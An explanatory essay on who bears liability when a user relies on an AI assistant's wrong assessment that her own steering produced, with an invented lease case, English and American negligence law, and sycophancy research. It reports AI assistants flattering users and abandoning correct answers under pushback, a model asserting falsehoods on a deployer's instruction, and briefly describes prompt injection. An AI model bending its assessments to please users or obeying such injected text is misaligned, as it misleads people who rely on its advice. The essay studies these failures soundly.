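# Who is liable when a user relies on an AI assessment that the user pushed the system toward?

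## What does it mean to push an AI toward an answer?

Tort law determines when one person must compensate another for harm, including money lost by acting on bad advice. People now often ask AI assistants for advice, and the way they ask can change the answer. Steering means anything in a user's messages, other than the relevant facts, that moves the system toward a particular conclusion, whether or not the user intends it. Sycophancy is a system's tendency to bend its assessment toward what the user seems to want or believe. Few courts have yet had to decide who bears the loss when a user relies on a wrong assessment that their own steering helped produce.

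### An invented example

The following case is invented. A woman rents a shop on a long lease. The lease contains a break clause, a term that allows the tenant to end the lease early, but only if she has paid everything she owes the landlord by the break date. She is two months behind with the rent. She asks an AI assistant whether the clause lets her leave. Because of the arrears, it does not. The assistant's final answer is nevertheless that she can go. She hands back the keys, the landlord holds her to the lease, and she loses $100,000. Only the conversation differs from one variant to the next:

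- Variant A: she asks a neutral question and gives all the facts, including the arrears.
- Variant B: she gives the same facts and adds that she is hoping for a yes.
- Variant C: the assistant's first answer is correct. She objects and tells it to look again, adding no new fact, until the answer changes.
- Variant D: she asks neutrally but leaves out the arrears.
- Variant E: she instructs the assistant to argue only the tenant's side, and afterwards treats the result as neutral advice.

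Real tenants do lose break rights this way. English courts have read the conditions of break clauses very strictly, as the law firm Katten warns in *Navigating Break Clauses in Commercial Leases* (2024). Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Break clauses* describes a High Court case, Avocet v Merol, in which a tenant's break failed because it had not paid interest on past late rent, even though the landlord had never asked for it. The interest was £130, according to JD Supra's *Break Clauses* (2013). Variant D is therefore realistic, because a detail that a shopkeeper would think too small to mention can reverse the correct answer.

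The variants differ in whether and how the user steers the assistant. *Designed to Agree*, a 2026 Stanford Law School commentary, supplies a rule for sorting them: legally relevant facts should change the answer, and the conclusion the user wants never should. Variant A contains no steering. In variant B, the user's hope should carry no weight, but the assistant might have got the lease wrong anyway, so its agreement with her is not enough to show sycophancy. Variant C depends on what the tenant types while she presses. A letter from the landlord waiving the arrears should change the answer, but her insistence should not. Variant D falls outside the definition of steering because nothing in its wording pushes in any direction, yet the user's message is again the reason the answer is wrong. In variant E, she pushes openly and gets what she asked for, and the mistake comes later, when she forgets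 what she asked for.

The same commentary divides the path from information to action into four stages. The system explains the law with the user's facts in view, applies the law to her case, changes its assessment because of the conclusion she wants, and then recommends a step or drafts a document. Sycophancy occurs at the third stage, and it is dangerous because it leads from explanation to action.

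The lawsuit behind the commentary is Nippon Life v. OpenAI, filed in Illinois. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability insurance dispute with Nippon and later wanted to reopen it. Her lawyer refused because she had signed a release. She uploaded the lawyer's response to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted, and the answer was yes. She dismissed her lawyers. According to Nippon's complaint, she then filed a motion that ChatGPT had drafted, and dozens more filings followed across two lawsuits. These are the insurer's allegations, not a court's findings. Her question resembles variant B, except that she suggested the answer in the question itself, without saying she hoped for it.

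### The parties

An AI system is not a legal person in English law, so a claim must name a person or a company, as the law firm Enyo Law explains in *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026). In the lease example, the tenant is the user. If she found the assistant on a property website, the business that runs the website is the deployer, and the company that trained the underlying model is the developer. If she used a general assistant that its maker offers directly to the public, one company fills both roles. "Provider" means either the deployer or the developer. A third person who never used the assistant may also be affected. For example, the tenant's brother might have guaranteed her rent and have to pay part of the $100,000. Nippon is in a similar position, as the target of filings that someone else produced with ChatGPT.

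Lawyers often divide the supply side more finely. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote the July 2026 statement *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group backed by the Ministry of Justice. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the solicitor Tom Whittaker, who advised on the statement, lists the parties it covers: data providers, foundation model developers, application developers, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties. Enyo Law adds that none of them can see the whole chain. This matters for steering because a developer may know how its training rewarded agreement but never see the tenant's messages, while the tenant knows what she typed but nothing about the training.

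The UKJT's statement does not bind any court, although Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability* (2026), expects judges to find it persuasive.

### What a claimant must prove

Negligence is the tort most likely to apply where no contract governs the loss. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to cause her the kind of harm she suffered. She must also prove that the defendant breached the duty, that the breach caused her loss, and that the loss was foreseeable. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's digest of the UKJT statement, sets out these elements.

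According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the UKJT thinks a court should look for careless acts that allowed the output, such as decisions in design, testing and deployment. A wrong answer is not in itself a breach, so the tenant would have to show that a reasonable provider would have done something differently, for example by testing whether its assistant gives way under pressure.

A breach usually counts as a cause of a loss only if the loss would not have happened but for the breach. If the tenant in variant C had already decided to leave and only wanted wording to justify it, she might have left even after a correct answer. Even if the answer did influence her, the size of the loss it caused depends on what she would otherwise have done. The wrong answer cost her the whole $100,000 if she would have paid the arrears and left validly. If she could not have found the money, she would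 have owed the rent anyway, and the answer cost her less.

### Why lost money is harder to recover than a broken leg

The tenant has lost money but has suffered no injury or property damage. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and courts are wary of claims for it. In *Khan v Meadows* (2021), the UK Supreme Court proposed six questions for any negligence claim. The first, as reproduced on the UKSC Blog, is whether the harm is actionable in negligence.

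In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (Cuéllar, 2019), the California Supreme Court explained why courts are wary of claims for purely financial loss. A gas storage facility near Los Angeles had leaked for about four months, some 15,000 people had moved out of the area, and local businesses had lost their customers. The businesses sued for lost income, and the court unanimously rejected the claim. California courts presume a duty of care where carelessness causes physical harm to people or property, but recovery for purely financial loss is "the exception, not the rule". Financial loss tends to spread further than physical damage, passing foreseeably from a shop to its suppliers and their employees. The businesses proposed a boundary five miles from the leak, but the court found no good reason to compensate a shop 4.9 miles away and refuse one at 5.1.

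The main exception is what California courts call a special relationship, in which the claimant was the intended beneficiary of a transaction that the defendant carried out carelessly. For example, a notary who botched a will was liable to the woman who should have inherited. Under the earlier ruling in *Bily v. Arthur Young*, however, auditors owe no general duty of care to investors who read their reports. Cuéllar recalled several reasons for that ruling. The audited company prepares the accounts on which the auditor relies, the report is a professional opinion and not a simple statement of fact, and the investors in the case had ways to protect themselves.

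A provider could use all of those reasons against the tenant. She supplied the material for the assessment, received an opinion about a lease, and could have shown the lease to a lawyer. The analogy is imperfect, though, because *Bily* protected auditors from claims by strangers, and the tenant is closer to a client, since the assistant produced its answer only for her. Neither decision concerned AI, and a court could reasonably go either way.

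According to the UKJT's January 2026 draft, English law also requires a special relationship for financial loss, in which the defendant has assumed responsibility to the claimant. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer summarises the draft in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*.

The user would start from a stronger position if the conversation had been about chest pain. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that dangerous medical advice from ChatGPT delayed care until a massive pulmonary embolism occurred. If the allegation is true, the injury is bodily, and the analysis would start from the ordinary presumption of a duty.

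### When a contract comes first

A contract between the user and the provider may settle much of the question of liability before tort law applies. The UKJT expects contract to be the main basis on which parties in the AI supply chain allocate losses. For an ordinary user, the contract is the terms she accepted when she opened her account.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require the user not to rely on output as a sole source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice, to evaluate it before using it, and to use it at her "sole risk". They limit OpenAI's total liability to $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. A tenant who had paid $20 a month could recover at most $240 of her $100,000. She would also have to take the claim to an arbitrator, unless she had opted out in time or the claim was small enough for a small claims court.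 Disputes like hers may therefore end without a public judgment.

Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes this kind of disclaimer as a common way for developers, including Google and Anthropic, to shift liability to users. It also reports that OpenAI prohibits using the service for tailored advice that requires a license unless a licensed professional is involved. OpenAI could argue that the tenant broke this rule just by asking about her own lease.

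OpenAI's restrictions on liability apply only as far as the law permits, and users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area have separate terms. If the tenant used a property website, her contract is probably with the website's owner, who may have promised her more than the developer promised the owner. Her brother did not agree to any terms, but if he sued OpenAI, his sister might have to cover its losses. She runs a shop, and the terms require business users to cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims over their use of the service.

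According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a professional in England generally owes a duty of reasonable care in tort as well as under the contract, unless the contract is inconsistent with the tort duty.

### Which facts about the steering could matter

If the contract does not bar the tenant's claim and a court accepts that the provider owed her a duty, her messages become evidence. The UKJT's draft anticipates that courts will look at how a person prompted the system, because the prompts may both influence the response and show what that person understood.

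The tenant knows what she typed, but she may not know that typing it could change the answer. In variant C she has seen a correct answer and rejected it, whereas in variant B she may have thought of her hope as small talk. In variant D she might have concealed the arrears or never guessed that they mattered. What she knew matters because a claimant's own carelessness can reduce her damages. The UKJT's example, which Mishcon de Reya relays, is a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it has serious hazards another route would avoid. According to Enyo Law, the UKJT thinks a court is less likely to find such fault in a non-commercial user than in a commercial one. A shopkeeper with no lawyer does not fit neatly into either category.

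A developer can foresee that some users will steer a chatbot by saying what they hope to hear. Stanford Law School's commentary quotes a UN scientific panel, which reported in July 2026 that chatbots have developed sycophancy because people prefer responses that agree with them. The UKJT thinks that the developer of a narrowly targeted tool may owe a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, hard to detect and harmful. Users will find it hard to detect an error that tells them what they want to hear. Providers have a better argument that they could not foresee errors caused by facts the user left out. But a company that sells an assistant for commercial leases might foresee that tenants will forget to mention arrears, and could design the assistant to ask.

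The wording of the final answer matters too. In variant E the assistant might label its text as the tenant's side of the argument, or end by concluding without qualification that she is entitled to leave. In variant C it might note that nothing in the lease has changed since its first answer, or describe the reversal as the result of a fresh review. The wording matters even more if the tenant forwards only the last message to her brother, who could not otherwise tell that she had asked for anything but an independent assessment.

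## How much does a user's wording change the answer?

Researchers have found that how much a user's wording changes an AI system's answer depends mostly on the question. Recent models almost never abandon a fact they can check in one step, but they endorse most of the personal choices users press them to support. A legal question like the tenant's falls somewhere between these extremes.

### How training produces agreement

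A developer builds a chat assistant in two broad stages, first training a model to predict text and then adjusting it to produce answers that people like. The second stage usually uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same message and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on those choices so that it gives higher scores to the kind of answer people tend to pick. The developer then tunes the assistant to produce answers that score highly.

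Models learn to agree with users through human ratings. Earlier research, summarised in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed what happens when a model is tuned on that preference in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In their idealised version, an answer's probability after tuning is proportional to its probability before tuning multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the tuning.

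As an invented example, suppose a user states a false belief, the untuned model agrees in 30 of 100 replies, and agreeing replies earn one point more than corrections. The tuned model agrees in 54 replies with β = 1 and in 76 with β = 2. If the untuned model agreed in only one reply out of 100, tuning at β = 1 would raise that to about three. Tuning therefore increases agreement with the false belief most where the model was unsure to begin with. If raters reliably scored corrections above agreement, the same process would reduce agreement.

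Shapira and colleagues also measured actual reward models and found that a bias toward agreement was common. They derived a small penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. A claimant arguing that an agreeable assistant is defective could cite this penalty as a safer design.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has reported that an update to GPT-4o, a model people used through ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and could see the problem by Sunday the 27th. It changed the assistant's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

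OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user had also made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

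For a negligence claim, the relevant evidence is what OpenAI knew before it launched the GPT-4o update. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI went with the users. It later called this "the wrong call" and said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. This is OpenAI's own account and has not been tested by cross-examination. Still, a developer that released an assistant after May 2025 would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the effects of training on user approval.

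Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, argues in *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* (2026) that OpenAI should have notified the affected users and told them which messages came from the withdrawn version. Without that notice, a tenant who had asked about her lease on 26 April 2025 would have to work this out from the dates. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), which Meyer wrote with two other former federal officials, lists open questions about developers generally. One that a claimant's lawyers would want answered is whether developers have compared more and less agreeable versions to see which keeps more paying customers.

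### When only the user's opinion changes

*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) defines sycophancy causally, as a model giving an answer that would have been different if the user had taken a different stance on the same content. An experiment on sycophancy therefore has to keep the facts the same while changing the user's stance.

In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) put about 42,000 factual questions, each with one short correct answer, to 14 models that anyone can download. They asked each question on its own, then again with a user's right or wrong opinion attached in one of 21 phrasings. The answers of all 14 models shifted toward the user's opinion.

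Accuracy fell most, to 28%, when the user presented a wrong answer as a shared view ("We think the answer is X") and then asked what "we" think. That was about half the accuracy on the bare question. Crediting the wrong answer to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points, while an opinion the user admitted being unsure about had the least influence. It made little difference whether users claimed expertise in the subject or had none, or whether they called the project very important or were only curious.

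A user who states her guess as a fact therefore runs a greater risk than one who admits to guessing. But stating an opinion can also help, because a correct one raised the accuracy of every model. The experiment is limited evidence about the tenant because it did not include ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and wrong opinions swayed larger models less than smaller ones. Every phrasing it tested also asserted an answer, whereas the tenant in variant B only says that she is hoping for a yes.

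Some of the effect of wording may have little to do with pleasing the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes attributing the same wrong claim to the user or to another source and checking whether the model follows both. If it does, part of what looks like flattery is a general tendency to treat whatever appears in the conversation as evidence. Seo and colleagues' result for the unnamed expert suggests this. The tenant might sway the model as much by typing that a friend in the property business says she can leave as by saying she thinks so herself.

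According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), earlier work found that formatting changes that didn't affect the meaning could shift a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Anyone who reruns a conversation for a court would have to separate the effect of the user's hopes from the effect of formatting.

### When the user disputes a correct answer

In variant C the assistant starts with the right answer and the tenant objects until it changes. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested this situation with 200 questions they wrote and eight recent models from eight developers, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In each conversation the model first answered with no hint of the user's view. A scripted user then pushed a particular answer in three increasingly insistent messages. Where the question had a right answer, the user pushed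 a wrong one. Two other AI models graded the replies. On a sample where the two graders agreed, a majority of three human annotators reached the same label in 118 of 120 cases.

The table shows the share of conversations in which the model had adopted the user's answer by the end, excluding those in which it agreed from the start.

| Type of question | Conversations ending in the user's answer |
|---|---|
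| Facts that one lookup settles | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the user | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles where the refutation takes 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| Quantities that nobody has measured | 8.0% |
| Contested public policy | 13.1% |
| Personal choices about wellbeing | 77.0% |

The model gave way more often when the user's claim was harder to check. None of the 200 questions was about a contract, so any comparison with the lease is loose. If the tenant has told the assistant that she owes two months' rent, the clause and the arrears give the answer in one step, as in the easy puzzles. If her break fails because of interest nobody has demanded, the assistant has to read several clauses together to see why, which is more like the hard puzzles. If she asks whether she is right to leave, her question is closer to those in the last row.

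Yang and colleagues then found that, on the hard puzzles, models gave up their answer in 3.5% of conversations when they could reliably solve the puzzle and adopted the user's answer in 35.5% when they could not. The difference matters for causation because in most of the second group the model's first answer was also wrong. Those users pushed the model from one wrong answer to another, so a neutral question would not have given them the right one.

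All of these figures come from models with extended reasoning switched off, so they answered without first working through the problem at length. When the researchers repeated the test on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning at its maximum, neither accepted a wrong answer on any puzzle or equation. On personal choices, Sonnet 5's rate fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, while Luna's barely changed, from 91.0% to 89.6%. If a property website runs its assistant with reasoning off, that choice belongs to the deployer, and the tenant may never learn that there was a safer setting.

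The style of the pressure made little difference. Plain repetition succeeded in 15.0% of conversations, slightly more often than fallacious arguments or emotional appeals. Timing mattered much more, since 84% of the final concessions first appeared right after the first push. A defendant who portrays variant C as a long campaign by the tenant may find that the tenant's first objection caused nearly all of the change in the assessment.

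A user can change a model's answer without proposing a different one. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for models working inside agent software, a bare "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers, and an explicit false claim by the user changed between 15% and 34%. An older study of ten models, cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that "Are you sure?" flipped 46% of classifications. The tasks differ, so the figures do not show how much models have improved. Both studies show that a cautious user can turn a correct answer into a wrong one by asking the assistant to confirm it, which is awkward for a provider whose terms tell users to check the output.

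### Do longer conversations make it worse?

In theory, a user's wording could change the answer gradually. Shapira and colleagues treat everything the user has written so far as part of the input, so a position can build up over many messages without the user ever stating it outright. According to Stanford Law School's commentary, a system may pass a single-question test and still drift as the exchange lengthens.

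Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether repeated pressure changes more answers than a single push. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that, in all three models tested, wrong opinions repeated over several rounds flipped more answers than a single opinion, on questions the models had shown they could answer. But in *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a test of five models that handle images as well as text, repeated pressure sometimes had less effect. Grok 4.2 Reasoning gave way in its reasoning in 37% of cases under a single push and 11% over several turns, compared with 61% and 57% for Mistral Small 4.

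Models also sometimes take back a concession. Yang and colleagues found that models adopted the user's answer in the last reply in 13.2% of conversations, and in at least one reply after the first push in 16.5%. A tenant who acted on a wrong answer in the third message might therefore have a transcript that ends with the correct one. These are all short, scripted exchanges, so they provide little evidence about a user who returns to the same worry for weeks with the assistant's memory switched on.

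### What developers report about their newest models

Developers now test for sycophancy before release, and Anthropic's reports give a sense of the evidence this testing could offer a court. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more likely to give replies that were too discouraging or moralising. Yang and colleagues' results show that Sonnet 5 can still be sycophantic about personal choices.

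Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a test in which an AI investigator holds about 4,100 simulated sessions with each version and another AI scores the transcripts on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Anthropic cautions that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on the scenarios. A judge therefore cannot use them to work out how likely one user was to receive a skewed answer.

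The same document reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows a system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) that tells it to assert something false that it judges fairly harmless. So the deployer, as well as the user, can push an assistant toward an answer. A website that instructs its assistant to be encouraging about tenants' rights may have done some of the pushing before the tenant asks a question.

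### How agreeable answers affect the people who read them

A changed answer causes a loss only if someone acts on it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports the main experiments on how agreeable answers affect people. The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. One set of 2,000 cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

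The Decoder, a technology news site, cites the example of a person who hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

The study's headline figure is that AI endorsed users 49% more often than humans did. This gap seems to be in percentage points rather than a relative increase, because the paper charts each model's difference from the human baseline, which was 39% on general advice questions. The models tested, including GPT-4o, are an old generation, so the figure is best read as a historical result.

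The findings about people should stay current for longer. In three experiments with 2,405 American participants, the researchers compared the effects of an agreeable answer with those of one critical of what the user had done. Two experiments used imagined conflicts, and in the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI over eight turns. Those who talked to the agreeable version came away 25% more convinced that they were in the right, about one point on a seven-point scale, and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, at up to 62% and 28%. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, three quarters apologised or admitted fault after the critical answer, compared with half after the agreeable one.

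Participants rated the agreeable answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the system again.

These results bear on the argument that the tenant had already made up her mind. Even people already in a real quarrel shifted after one conversation, so an answer can strengthen a decision that someone is leaning toward. However, the experiments concerned personal conflicts, not money or contracts. They had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from the critical answers. They also measured averages across groups, while a court has to decide what influenced one person.

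### Do users notice, and do warnings help?

Whether the tenant was careless depends partly on whether an ordinary person would have noticed that the AI was echoing their view. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' studies often described the agreeable AI as "objective" or "fair", even when it was doing this. Those who saw the AI as more objective were also more strongly affected. Personality, demographics and attitudes to AI did not account for the results, and the researchers concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible.

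This is strong evidence that people mistake agreement for neutrality. It is weaker evidence that they overlook their own part in eliciting that agreement, because the researchers, rather than the participants' wording, determined which kind of answer each person received.

General warnings seem to offer little protection. In one of the experiments, half the participants believed the reply came from a person and half believed it came from an AI. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted the source less and rated its advice lower, but the agreeable reply influenced both groups equally. Changing a warm tone to a machine-like one made no difference either. A notice under the chat window that she was talking to an AI would therefore probably not have protected the tenant, and a request in the terms to evaluate the output would not have warned her that her own phrasing may have shaped it. Cheng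 and colleagues suggest more specific notices, or teaching people about sycophancy, but tested neither.

Yang and colleagues recommend stating the question without suggesting an answer, asking for evidence and competing arguments on matters of judgment, and breaking hard problems into steps that are easy to check. This advice would help if people followed it, but it is based on how models behave. The study did not examine whether users know the advice or would follow it with $100,000 at stake.

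The Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Braden Hall and William Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One affirmed people's views, one challenged them, and the third was a popular model with its default settings. People enjoyed the affirming chatbot more than the challenging one and were more inclined to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies. The default model's effects were close to those of the affirming one.

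Lee also reports a Georgia Tech simulation in which a single instruction not to simply agree reduced replies that endorsed delusions by 73.8%. A provider could write such an instruction for everyone, but ChatGPT also lets users write their own, so a defendant might say that the tenant should have written one. Hall and Hart's results suggest that most people would rather keep the assistant that agrees with them.

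## Who answers for a chatbot's false statement?

The tenant's most obvious claim for her $100,000 is negligent misstatement, the tort that covers a false statement made without reasonable care that causes loss to someone who relies on it. Judges developed it for bankers, accountants and surveyors, who wrote their own letters and reports, whereas no human writes a chatbot's answer. A court therefore has to decide whose statement the answer was, and whether that person owed the tenant a duty of care, before it can consider what her steering contributed.

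### A bank's reference

English judges long refused damages for careless words that caused only financial loss, unless the speaker had lied, broken a contract or owed a special duty of loyalty. The House of Lords, then the highest court, changed this in Hedley Byrne v Heller (1964). Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, was about to book space for a client, Easipower, on terms that made the agency liable for the bill. Through its own bank, it asked Easipower's bank, Heller, whether Easipower was financially sound. Heller replied, without charge, that Easipower could meet its ordinary business commitments, though the sums were larger than Heller usually saw. Easipower collapsed, and the agency lost about £17,000.

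The judges agreed that a bank could owe a duty of care in this situation, although it had no contract with the agency and took no fee. Lord Reid reasoned that a person who knows someone is trusting his skill and judgment can stay silent, answer while making clear that he accepts no responsibility, or simply answer. If he simply answers, he accepts some responsibility for taking care. Heller had headed its reply "without responsibility", so the agency lost.

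Lawyers call this an assumption of responsibility. The test is objective, so a company can meet it without ever having thought about the matter. In Caparo v Dickman (1990), a case about company auditors, Lord Oliver said that the responsibility usually arises when the adviser knows or can infer what the advice is for, and knows that it will reach a particular person or a member of an identifiable group who will probably act on it without making separate inquiries.

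The tenant typed her purpose into the chat, but nobody at the company read it, and no English court has decided whether the company then "knows" it. The UKJT's January 2026 draft leaned toward the user on part of this question. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the UKJT thought a developer could be liable to a group, such as the visitors to a website, without knowing about the individual user or what the chatbot told her. But the developer would generally need to know that people were likely to act on the information for a known purpose. An assistant on a site for commercial tenants easily meets that condition, while a general-purpose assistant may not.

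### The American rules

Many American courts start from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law. Section 552 applies to anyone who, in the course of business, supplies false information to guide others in their business transactions. The supplier is liable for the resulting financial loss if they did not use reasonable care or competence in obtaining or communicating the information and the recipient justifiably relied on it. They are liable only to the people they meant to guide, or knew the recipient meant to pass the information to, and only for the intended transaction or one much like it.

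The tenant fits the section's wording because her lease of a shop is a business transaction. A person who asks the same assistant whether to leave a flat, or whether to trust her own lawyer, would have a harder time fitting it. The user need not have paid for the answer, because the Institute's commentary treats information that a business gives in the course of its work as given for gain. The word "communicating" also fits a complaint about sycophancy, since a model trained on sound legal texts may still skew its answer toward what the user wants to hear. The tenant's brother, who guaranteed the rent, would probably need to show that the provider knew she would pass the answer on to him.

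States apply the section differently. In Illinois, where Nippon Life is suing OpenAI, a plaintiff can generally recover purely financial loss for negligent misstatement only from a defendant whose business is supplying information to guide others in their business dealings. Illinois courts exclude firms whose information merely accompanies something else they sell. An airline would have a good argument that its chatbot only helps it sell tickets. A company that sells subscriptions to an assistant that answers questions looks much more like an information business. Illinois might therefore expose the general assistant to more liability than the service bot, the reverse of what English commentators expect.

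Section 311 sets a separate rule for physical harm. A person who negligently gives false information is liable for such harm when it results from the recipient acting in reasonable reliance on that information. The rule doesn't require a business transaction, and it also protects third parties whom the speaker should expect the recipient's action to endanger. If a driver asks an assistant whether a medicine causes drowsiness, is wrongly told that it doesn't and hits a cyclist, the cyclist could also invoke the rule. The Florida pastor's claim over ChatGPT's medical advice is the kind that section 311 describes.

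### Which losses the duty covers

A careless adviser is not liable for every loss that follows from the advice. In the UK Supreme Court case *Khan v Meadows* (2021), a woman had consulted a doctor to find out whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, and the doctor wrongly reassured her. She had a son with haemophilia, who was also autistic. She would have ended the pregnancy had she known about the gene. She recovered the extra costs of the haemophilia but not those of the autism, because the consultation had been only about haemophilia.

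In the other decision, Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton, the society's auditors had told it that it could use hedge accounting, which let it set changes in the value of certain financial contracts (interest-rate swaps) against the mortgages the swaps protected. This made its finances look steady, and it bought more swaps. In 2013 the auditors admitted that their advice was wrong. The corrected accounts showed that the society had less capital than regulators required, and it closed the swaps early at a cost of more than £32 million.

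The Supreme Court considered the purpose of the advice, which was to tell the society whether its accounts would allow it to pursue its plan with the capital it had. The loss came from exactly the risk on which the society had sought advice, so it fell within the scope of the auditors' duty. The court halved the damages because the society's managers had matched swaps to mortgages badly in an overambitious version of the plan.

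Both decisions follow the six questions mentioned earlier. A court first decides whether the harm is actionable. It then asks which risks the duty was meant to guard against, whether the defendant breached it, and whether the breach in fact caused the loss. Next, it checks that each part of the loss is sufficiently connected to the subject of the duty. Finally, it excludes any part that is too remote, that has a different effective cause, or that the claimant could reasonably have avoided. The tenant has a good case for recovering her $100,000, because she asked whether she could leave and lost the money by leaving invalidly. If she also lost money by taking a new shop in a street with no passing trade, she would bear that loss herself.

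Jasper Wong, writing in *Counsel*, the magazine of the English Bar, applies the six questions to chatbots. Wong thinks the principles for human advisers suggest that a provider owes a duty, and expects its scope to be the hardest point. Much would depend on how the provider describes its product. If it sells an "intelligent assistant", Wong suggests, the duty might cover the information and advice one would expect of a human secretary. A duty of that scope would not help the tenant much, since few people ask a secretary to interpret a break clause.

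The chatbot may also describe itself in conversation, for example as an expert in leases. If only the contract and the fixed warnings counted, a provider could eliminate its duty with a general disclaimer. Wong finds this odd, because a human who gave detailed legal advice for a fee could not do the same. If everything the chatbot said counted, a user could enlarge the provider's duty by manipulating the chatbot. People already use prompt injection, text written to make a model disregard its instructions, to draw out statements the provider never wanted. Wong expects a court to avoid both extremes and weigh each representation in light of its purpose.

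Wong's solution is sensible but limited, because the tenant in variant C is not a hacker. She kept objecting to a correct answer until it changed, which many ordinary users do without thinking of it as manipulation.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known decision on a chatbot's false statement came from a small-claims tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died in Ontario, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy excluded claims after travel, and the chatbot's reply included a link to the page that stated the policy correctly.

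Moffatt booked flights both ways and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the problem. The airline still refused the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed a duty of care because it was providing a service to a consumer. It argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected this "remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a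 fixed page or a chatbot.

The law firm Lerners reports that Moffatt had not read the linked page. Rivers still found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable. Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust the page titled "Bereavement travel" more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees.

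Several features of the case limit its use as a precedent. The tribunal handles claims of up to $5,000, and its decisions do not bind courts. Air Canada filed almost no evidence. It gave none about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. In a 2024 message to a mailing list of private-law scholars, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Steve Hedley of University College Cork called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially.

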